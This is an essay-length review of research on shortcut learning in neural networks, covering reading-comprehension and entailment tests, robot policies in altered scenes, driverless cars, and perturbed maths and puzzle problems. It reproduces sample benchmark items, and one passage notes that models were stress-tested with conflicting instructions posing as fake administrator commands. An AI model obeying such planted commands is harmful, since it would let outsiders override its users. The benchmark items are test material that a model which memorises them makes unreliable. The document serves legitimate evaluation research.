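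In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained systems on reading tests after scrambling either the questions or the passages. On some tests, the systems hardly needed both. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads twenty sentences of a story and fills a gap in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one system scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it. On four of the twenty tasks in bAbI, a set of computer-generated stories, systems scored over 80% without knowing the question.

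SQuAD did much better in this study. A system with an F1 of 79 on the full task scored 4 without the passage and 15 without the question. Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually carefully designed. But a year earlier, Jia and Liang had shown that decoys easily misled systems trained on it, so a system can need all of a test's input to score well and still use that input crudely.

### Setting a shortcut against the right answer

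A more direct method is to guess which shortcut a system uses and write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that entailment systems assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This assumption gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

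They built a test called HANS from this idea and two narrower versions of it. One version assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other assumes that a premise entails any complete clause within it. Half of the 30,000 items are true entailments, which the shortcut gets right, and the other half are not, so the shortcut gets them wrong.

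Four systems trained on MNLI, including the language model BERT, nearly always recognised the true entailments in HANS. On the other half of the test, where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Online workers averaged 76% and did equally well on both halves, so they were not using the shortcut. Three linguists averaged 97%.

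BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since it had done well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, but little in MNLI trained it to use that knowledge. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which a system could treat as a separate cue.

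Together, these examples make up less than 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so BERT's 84% accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test cannot have come mainly from the strict form of the shortcut that HANS tests. A looser tendency to favour entailment when the sentences share many words could have contributed more.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found a more extreme case. The task gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right statement says that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one says that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had concluded that nobody could solve it just by looking at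 words and phrases.

BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average of untrained people. But it could reach 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items. In those items, the statement with "not" was right 61% of the time.

To cancel out such cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of every item with the claim negated, which made the other statement the correct one. Each word therefore appeared equally often in correct and incorrect statements. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the new test, which is chance level, and reached 53% in its best run.

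Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". For this training set, that is a fair conclusion from a score at chance. But BERT had only 1,210 training examples, full of misleading cues, so the result doesn't show what it could have learned from better ones. It also doesn't show that BERT's successes on other tests came from such cues. The experiments on entailment and argument show that datasets contained shortcuts and that trained networks used them. They don't show that every success depended on a shortcut, and the results on the hard items in SNLI and MNLI are evidence against that.

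### Were the datasets to blame?

A defender of deep learning can say that the networks did what they were trained to do and that the problem was the datasets. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT and two of the other systems then did very well on HANS. The fourth system ignores word order, so it could not solve some of the items regardless of training.

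They also left some sentence types out of the extra training to test whether BERT would generalize to them. BERT handled new sentences beginning with words like "certainly" and "probably". But when the only passive sentences in the extra examples were non-entailments, it got every true entailment with a passive wrong. Better data clearly helped, but BERT had probably replaced some of its old shortcuts with new ones that were just as crude.

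Pretraining helped too. Jia and Liang's systems had learned to answer questions almost entirely from SQuAD, whereas BERT and its successors first trained on large amounts of ordinary text and only then on the task. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that researchers kept citing the 2017 failures as if they applied to newer systems. Bowman had helped to create SNLI and was also one of the researchers who exposed its artefacts. He compared the F1 scores of three systems on Jia and Liang's test:

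| System | Original passages | One random decoy | Worst decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score had roughly halved, but one random decoy still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about 3 for people.

Bowman also warned against tests built from examples that a chosen system gets wrong. Any imperfect system will score zero on a test that contains only its own mistakes, however rare those mistakes are. This is a reason to prefer the random decoys to the worst ones. The warning applies less to HANS, whose items came from templates, but HANS also doesn't show how often the shortcut fails in ordinary text.

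### Current language models

Bowman knew of no results on the decoy test for systems newer than XLNet, and a search found none for language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from other tests with distracting text. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that adding four plausible fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91 to 77 on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors still cause failures, including in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

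In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), adding passages that conflicted with the right answer lowered scores on medical questions from 35% to 23%. This is a different problem from Jia and Liang's, whose distractors left the right answer intact. A false medical passage could mislead even a careful reader who had no other source.

When researchers train BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way, it still learns the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for. In *UNMASK* (2026), such a model scored 85% on MNLI but averaged only about 10% on the HANS items where word overlap points to the wrong answer, with large differences between runs. This result from a small model trained on MNLI can't be carried over to a large language model that answers from instructions, but word overlap may affect large models as well. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they mostly did better on entailment pairs with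 similar wording than on paraphrased versions. Performance also tended to vary with sentence length, so overlap may not be the whole reason.

The most informative recent experiment is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight large language models after deleting words from entailment items. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

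R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (original score − chance)

For example, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT trained on MNLI, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when the nouns were removed. Chance is 33.3%, so RoBERTa kept 72% of its advantage over chance. The seven large models that answered directly kept 36–70% of theirs. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, these seven kept only 14–29%. The eighth, the reasoning model Grok 4.7, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each dataset.

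The models' training data may have contained MNLI items, a problem called contamination, and the models may have recognised these items even without the nouns. Two of the models belong to the OLMo 3 family, whose developers publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for the premises. Answers to items whose premises appeared there were no more robust than answers to the rest.

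Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new items that the models could not have seen. Most of the items used sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across eight models, except in the last row, which covers seven.

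| What the model saw | Measure | MNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Everything except nouns | Advantage kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | Advantage kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were deleted, every model kept more of its advantage on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The reverse happened in every model when only nouns and verbs were left, because this deletion removes words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of the cues. So current models can use the same kind of cue that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018, even on items they cannot have memorised.

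This doesn't mean that the models depend on such cues when the sentences are complete, because they had to give a label even when the deleted words made it impossible to work out the right one. A sensible person forced to choose would also guess "contradiction" on seeing "never". Tests with missing input are also harder to interpret now that models have learned so much. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, five of the models kept 64–89% of their advantage without any of the supporting passages. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were probably using what they had already learned about biomedicine.

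The cue-free items, when shown in full, are better evidence of what the models can do. All eight models labelled at least 93% of them correctly, so the known cues cannot explain their success. However, the items were easy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label, and only one volunteer checked most of the items. The eight models included only one from OpenAI, GPT-4o from 2024, and none from Anthropic or Google.

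## Robots and driverless cars outside their training conditions

Marcus expected robots to have the same trouble as game-playing agents. In 2018, he wrote that robotic systems "generally fail to generalize abstract plans well in novel environments". "Put the dishes in the sink" is an abstract plan because a person can carry it out in any kitchen. He suspected that neural networks would struggle with such plans because the networks learn correlations among features in a flat list, without a hierarchy in which a large task contains smaller ones. He also wrote that driverless cars might disappoint.

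### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the robots in recent tests run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web. People then demonstrate tasks, for example by steering the robot remotely, and a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the movements. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all the demonstrations, of

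log π(a | o, ℓ)

where o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors register, ℓ is the instruction, a is the next short run of movements in the demonstration, and π is the probability the network gives to those movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a report from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, note that this can be treated as next-word prediction with movements in place of words.

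The formula doesn't require the network to use the instruction. If a certain table appears in the demonstrations with only one task, the network can predict the right movements from the picture alone. A network that ignores the instruction will then match the demonstrations as well as one that follows it, just as an agent that ran right in CoinRun earned the same reward as one that went for the coin.

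### Altered scenes in a simulator

Researchers mostly compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a bottle and placing it in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved too little for a viewer to notice. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time on these tests.

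In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change to find out what explained such scores. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed by the ten models, and the results for two of the better-known ones.

| Change to the task | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Outside camera moved or turned | 28.5 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
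| Arm starts in a different pose | 30.5 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Blur or other image noise | 50.8 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Objects added, or target moved | 60.9 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Different lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Instruction reworded | 65.3 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Different table or wall textures | 67.5 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

Some versions doubled the camera's distance from the scene or swung it a long way round, which are larger changes than the "modest" ones Fei and colleagues describe. OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, completed 60% of tasks after the outside camera moved, while a version without the wrist camera completed only 17%. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its close-up view of an object stays much the same wherever the outside camera is.

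Changing the robot's starting pose is a better test of Marcus's claim because it resembles raising the paddle in Breakout. The objects and the camera angle stay the same. A model that had learned to bring the gripper to the bottle should still succeed from a slightly different start, but π0's success rate fell from 94% to 7%.

Success also dropped sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target object, although five of the ten models did nearly as well when irrelevant objects were added to the scene. Zhou and colleagues moved the object progressively farther. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once it had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and the newer π0.5 failed at about 0.4. The arm often reached for the place where the object had been during training.

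Both groups also found that some models barely used the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and it did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks. Its performance fell substantially only on the set with the longest tasks. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects on the table, success dropped nearly to zero and the models still tended to reach for the soup. In LIBERO-PRO, a model made almost the same movements when the instruction to pick up the salad dressing was replaced with "xxx". It also grasped at the empty spot when the bottle was missing.

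The grasp at empty air is weaker evidence than it looks, because no demonstration showed a robot what to do when the object is absent. The soup and the sauce are a fairer test because the instruction has one right answer and the robot can see it. Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but that goes too far. Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, and it would not have affected a model that ignored language. Some of the models evidently respond to the words without understanding them well. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as both indifferent to nonsense and severely sensitive to paraphrase, which is possible only if the effect of wording varies with the model and the task.

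In one of their examples, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do both in order. This is a failure of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. The example is directly relevant to abstract plans and fits what Marcus wrote about hierarchy, though it is a single illustration rather than a measured rate.

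### Adding altered scenes to the training

LIBERO gives a model hardly any reason to learn that positions and camera angles vary, so the model's defenders can make the same reply as A3C's defenders. Fei and colleagues tested this reply by generating more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 56% to 93%, and its overall score on the altered tasks rose from 68% to 80%. But when the arm started in a different pose, its success rate rose only from 22% to 30%. The same software produced the new training scenes and the test scenes, so Marcus could call the improvement interpolation, as with CoinRun's levels.

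More varied training data can also worsen performance under the original conditions. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained with one camera position completed 91% of the standard tasks and 17% of those with a moved camera. Adding demonstrations from other camera positions raised the moved-camera rate to 75% but lowered the standard rate to 79%. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of images showing the same moment from two angles, with an extra term in the objective to make its movements match across each pair. This version completed 94% of the standard tasks and 87% of those with a moved camera. The pairs directly train the model to make the same movements regardless of camera angle, which it would otherwise have to learn from unrelated examples.

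Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. None of the ten models that Fei and colleagues first tested completed more than 70% of the altered tasks overall. In *ΔWAM* (2026), a new model completed 87.8%, and π0.5 scored 2.1 points lower. The new model succeeded on 96% of tasks when the arm started in a different pose, formerly one of the hardest changes. Its remaining failures are concentrated in tasks with a moved camera, where it succeeded 61% of the time, or a different layout, where it succeeded 58%. Part of the rise may come from differences in the training demonstrations rather than better generalisation. Even so, the higher scores show that the collapse of 2025 was not a fixed property of such models.

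### Datasets that give the task away

Robot developers already train on far more data than LIBERO contains. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is a public collection of over a million recorded robot episodes, but models trained on it still generalise poorly. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They told three models trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task in the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

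OXE combines datasets that different laboratories recorded separately. Xing and colleagues compared the images in 27 of them and found that the datasets barely overlap and that each contains little variety, because a laboratory tends to film the same few tasks on the same table from the same angle. The background of a scene therefore identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the task.

Their mathematical model makes this precise. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as which object to pick up, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. Suppose that there are two datasets of equal size with no objects or angles in common, and that within each one the object and the angle are independent. The strength of the link between u and v in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

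4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of objects and angles in the two datasets, measured in bits. A single fixed value counts as 0 bits, two equally common values as 1 bit and four as 2 bits. If each dataset shows one object from one angle, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle gives the object away completely. With four objects and four angles in each dataset, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

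Variety within each dataset weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. The two datasets have no angles in common, so the angle still identifies which dataset a scene belongs to, no matter how many angles each one contains. Xing and colleagues also prove that the largest possible link shrinks as the datasets share more objects and angles, and disappears when they overlap fully. This helps to explain how a shortcut can remain even with a million episodes.

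They tried the idea on a real robot arm with two cameras. They trained π0 further on demonstrations of one task seen from the first camera and another task seen from the second. When they asked for the second task while the robot was using the first camera, it tended to perform the first task. Its success rate on such swapped combinations was 20%. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised the success rate to 75%. Adding artificially generated images of each original task from the other camera's position instead raised it from 20% to 55%.

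The result with the third object counts against the stronger version of Marcus's claim. The network learned from that object that the choice of camera was irrelevant, and applied this to the two original objects, although the new demonstrations never showed either original task from the other camera. The experiment was small and used one arm, and π0 had already been trained on a great deal of other robot data, but that data had not been enough to prevent the failure.

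Adding variety carelessly can do harm. In a simulated version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. A model called MiniVLA then failed every test that broke the usual pairing of task and angle, because the extra angles had created more shortcuts. The researchers say they have not identified which shortcuts the largest models take from OXE. They showed that this kind of data can cause the failures, but they did not measure how many of the failures it causes.

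### Training in more rooms and homes

If the variety of the data matters more than the amount, a robot should do better after a few demonstrations in each of many rooms than after many demonstrations in each of a few rooms. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested this with over 40,000 human demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Each network learned a single task, such as pouring water, in which the robot had to grasp a bottle, pour from it into a mug and put the bottle down on a coaster. The researchers varied the number of rooms, bottles and mugs, and demonstrations, then tested the robot in rooms and with objects that were not in its training data.

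They scored each trial between 0 and 1, and examined the shortfall from a perfect score. It followed a power law:

shortfall = β × Xᵅ

Here X is the number of rooms, objects or room-object pairs in the training data, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. Since α is negative, each doubling of X cuts the shortfall by the same proportion. Extra demonstrations in the same rooms soon stopped helping. In one comparison with 16 rooms and 64 objects, the robot did no better with 6,400 demonstrations than with 800.

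Robots trained in 32 rooms, with a different object in each and about 50 demonstrations per room, could pour water, put a computer mouse on its pad, fold towels and unplug chargers in eight new rooms. Their success rates ranged from 85% to 92.5%. Four people collected all the data for two of these tasks in one afternoon. The robots needed far fewer examples than CoinRun's thousands of levels would suggest, probably mostly because the vision part of the network had already learned from a huge number of ordinary images. When the researchers trained that part from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

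The power law also implies that eliminating the last few failures takes far more data. By the researchers' formula, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs of rooms and objects, about 37 times as many as the 32 that gave 0.93. Nobody has checked this forecast, which extends a line fitted to six points. The robots also had no instructions to follow, so the experiment did not test for the confusion of soup and sauce.

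Physical Intelligence has gone furthest in testing robots in unfamiliar places. Black and colleagues trained the company's π0.5 model on about 400 hours of demonstrations by two-armed wheeled robots in real homes, along with much more data from other kinds of robots, the web and other sources. This additional data made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. They then had the robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket in three homes that were not in the training data. Most of these tasks took two to five minutes, and the company reports that the robots succeeded consistently.

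In a more controlled experiment, Black and colleagues tested versions of the model in mock homes after training them on demonstrations from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves, so unfamiliar surroundings had almost stopped hurting performance on these tasks. The model did much worse without the data from other robots and the web. Leaving out only the web data mainly hurt its ability to pick out kinds of object it had never handled.

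π0.5 is also the most direct test of Marcus's remark about abstract plans. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the network first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up pillow", and then produces the movements for it. In the mock homes, it did slightly better when it chose these smaller tasks itself than when a human expert chose them. A trained network can therefore carry at least a simple plan into a new home. The plans all concerned familiar kinds of household chores, though, and the robots still made odd mistakes. One would open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away, and unfamiliar drawer handles gave persistent trouble.

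Marcus could answer, probably correctly, that a new kitchen resembles 104 other locations, but this would make his claim less restrictive. If ordinary unfamiliar homes count as part of the training space, a household robot could be useful without working outside it.

π0.5 succeeded in real homes but failed in LIBERO-PRO, where moving an object was enough to make it fail, probably because developers usually train a model further on LIBERO's own demonstrations before testing it there. Xing and colleagues found that further training on narrow data taught π0 a new shortcut despite its broad earlier training. If the same happened to π0.5, its earlier training on many homes would not have prevented these failures.

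### Independent tests on real robots

The evidence from unseen homes comes from the company that built the model, and independent tests are harder to interpret. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities and research institutes choose their own tasks and surroundings and compare two models without knowing which is which. More than 600 of these comparisons ranked the models more accurately than conventional tests at a single site. But a ranking doesn't measure how much worse each model performs in an unfamiliar place. *RoboColosseum* (2026) adds that the evaluators' freedom makes it hard to change one factor at a time, as Fei and colleagues did, and that RoboArena used only one type of robot.

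*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) compares familiar and altered conditions on a real robot. One of its seven models, ACT, succeeded in 9 of 50 familiar trials (18%) and about 3 of 40 altered ones (8%). The two sets of tasks were not identical, and with so few trials the difference could easily be chance. Developers' own figures also show a gap. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) says a robot folded towels in 67% of trials under familiar conditions and 43% when the robot, the workspace or the placement of the objects was new.

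Success rates may also exaggerate how ready a robot is for a real home. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, examined models on a benchmark of simulated household chores that scores only where the objects end up, so a robot can get full marks even if it does something dangerous along the way.

### Driverless cars

Marcus warned that the whole field of AI could face a sharp downturn if driverless cars proved unsafe once companies deployed them at scale, or if they never became fully autonomous after many promises. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the second outcome has not come about. It is less clear what the taxis show about deep learning.

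An operator chooses where and in what weather its cars drive, and usually maps the area in detail beforehand. The software may combine trained networks with hand-written rules, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. A good safety record is therefore evidence that the whole arrangement works, and Marcus could cite it to support his advice to use deep learning as one tool among several. His opponents could reply that the networks do the hardest part, recognising what is on the road and predicting what it will do next.

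Crash rates are also limited evidence because they average over a great deal of ordinary driving. A car could have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and still respond badly to a flooded street or a police officer's hand signals. One such mistake would not prove that a network had learned a superficial rule unless investigators knew what its training had included and which part of the system had failed. A test closer to the robot experiments would measure how much worse a car drives in a new city before the operator has mapped the streets or collected data there.

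## Altered reasoning problems, given to models and to people

Researchers can control an arithmetic problem far more precisely than a road or a kitchen. They can change one sentence, know what the new answer should be, and give the same problem to people. If Marcus is right that networks rely on familiar patterns, a language model should fail when a problem looks unfamiliar, even if it requires the same reasoning as familiar ones.

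### Apple's kiwi problem

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. How many kiwis does he pick in total? The undersized kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five undersized kiwis and answered 185.

The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple. They started from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems. Its questions are public, so they may have been in a model's training data. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and a program filled each template in 50 ways. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant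 remark like the one about small kiwis. They tested 25 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for six.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
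| Llama3-8B | 74 | 75 | 28 | 19 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. Extra conditions sharply lowered the small models' scores, but they also made the problems harder. Adding an irrelevant remark is the best test of Marcus's claim because it leaves the necessary arithmetic unchanged, and it lowered even o1-preview's score by 19 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, the models tended to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication.

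The researchers then showed models eight solved versions of the same question before asking the version with the remark. Several models did about as badly as before, although some weaker ones improved a great deal.

In some of these problems the right answer is clear. One problem lists the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items. That is wrong, but a person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation, since details in school problems usually matter. Jia and Liang had measured how often their decoys misled people, but Mirzadeh and colleagues tested only models.

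### Whether chance explains the variation

Each model's score also varied from one version of the test to another. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, though the versions differed only in names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant.

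Even a model of constant ability will not get the same score on every set of questions. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its scores on sets of n questions then have a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For Gemma2-9B, p is about 0.79 and n is 100, which gives an expected standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 3 points, so the variation was no larger than chance would produce.

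Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong model of reasoning, because a solver should get either every version of a question right or every version wrong, depending on whether they understand it. Their example is a student who can do all primary-school problems and no high-school ones, and who would therefore score 50% on every test with ten of each. Gemma2-9B, however, sometimes failed questions that it had answered correctly in their original form, even when only the names had changed.

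They concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. They also grant that people occasionally slip, but believe this is extremely rare on questions this easy. That is plausible, though they did not measure it. The dispute matters less for the irrelevant remarks, because chance could not plausibly explain GPT-4o's loss of 32 points.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models, most of them newer, on the same 100 questions. She generated 4,473 versions with increasingly severe alterations and recorded the severity at which each model's accuracy first fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled irrelevant sentences and padding well, but GPT-4o mini did not. Not all later models, therefore, have the weakness that Mirzadeh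 and colleagues found in every model they tested.

All four models failed in two other conditions. One added conflicting instructions, from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands. Whether a competent solver should ignore these is debatable, since following a later instruction is often reasonable. The other condition gave the problem an impossible premise, and the models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing this out. This second failure is closer to what Marcus had in mind, because the models applied a familiar procedure where it made no sense. But they reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing.

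### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, also from Apple, kept the rules of a puzzle the same and made it larger. This is the study that Marcus called a knockout blow. It used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight.
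- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a line must swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. With N of each colour this takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

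Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, mainly two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their length limit.

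The researchers gave the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and another for Checker Jumping, so that a model only had to follow the steps. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes.

The results also differed greatly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. It failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. That would fit Chollet's claim that success depends on a problem's familiarity rather than its complexity. But River Crossing also requires a solver to check several constraints at once, while a simple rule gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi. Without the training data, nobody can tell how much of the difference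 in results familiarity explains.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. The paper credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The limit on output length can explain why models failed the Tower of Hanoi with thirteen or more discs, but most models failed with far fewer. The models in these tests could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so writing out the solution takes about 2,550 tokens for eight discs, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve discs.

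Lawsen replies that models stop early to avoid an overly long list, and quotes output from one model that gives this reason. This may explain some unfinished answers, but it does not by itself explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Occasional errors could also make long answers fail. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it writes T tokens without a mistake with probability pᵀ. With 2,550 tokens, an accuracy of 99.99% per token gives a 77% chance of a perfect answer, but 99.9% gives only 8%. A model could therefore have learned the right rule and still nearly always fail. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so Shojaee and colleagues tested whether this randomness was to blame by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It failed at eight discs, where it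 had succeeded 18% of the time with random choice. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not occasional errors in general, because the most probable token can be wrong.

A person solving the puzzle can look at the discs, but these models had to keep track of them in text. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) removed that burden by having Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Performance still collapsed as the number of discs grew, so difficulty remembering the position cannot fully explain the collapse.

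Lawsen correctly identified an error in the River Crossing test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, at most five pairs can cross, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more and counted every answer as a failure. When the later study used only solvable puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

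The success with 100 pairs is not very impressive, because in a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The impossible puzzles did exaggerate the collapse, and Shojaee and colleagues now restrict their results to fewer than six pairs. But they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. Even if the models had memorised the rule, they could state it in a form that works for any number of discs, but they could not carry it out reliably step by step. The collapse is therefore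 better evidence of unreliable execution than of superficial learning. It is also unclear whether people would do much better, since Marcus himself conceded that many go wrong with eight discs, and the Apple study tested no people.

### Scrambled competition problems in 2026

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested newer models on harder problems. They took questions from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and rewrote each in 13 ways that preserve the mathematics:

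- **Changed words.** They inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swapped words for their opposites, or replaced terms with coded labels. The prompt defined the swaps and labels.
- **Mixed problems.** They interleaved two problems by line, by word or by letter, and told the model to solve only one.
- **Reversed text.** They reversed the order of the sentences, the order of the words or the letters within each word.
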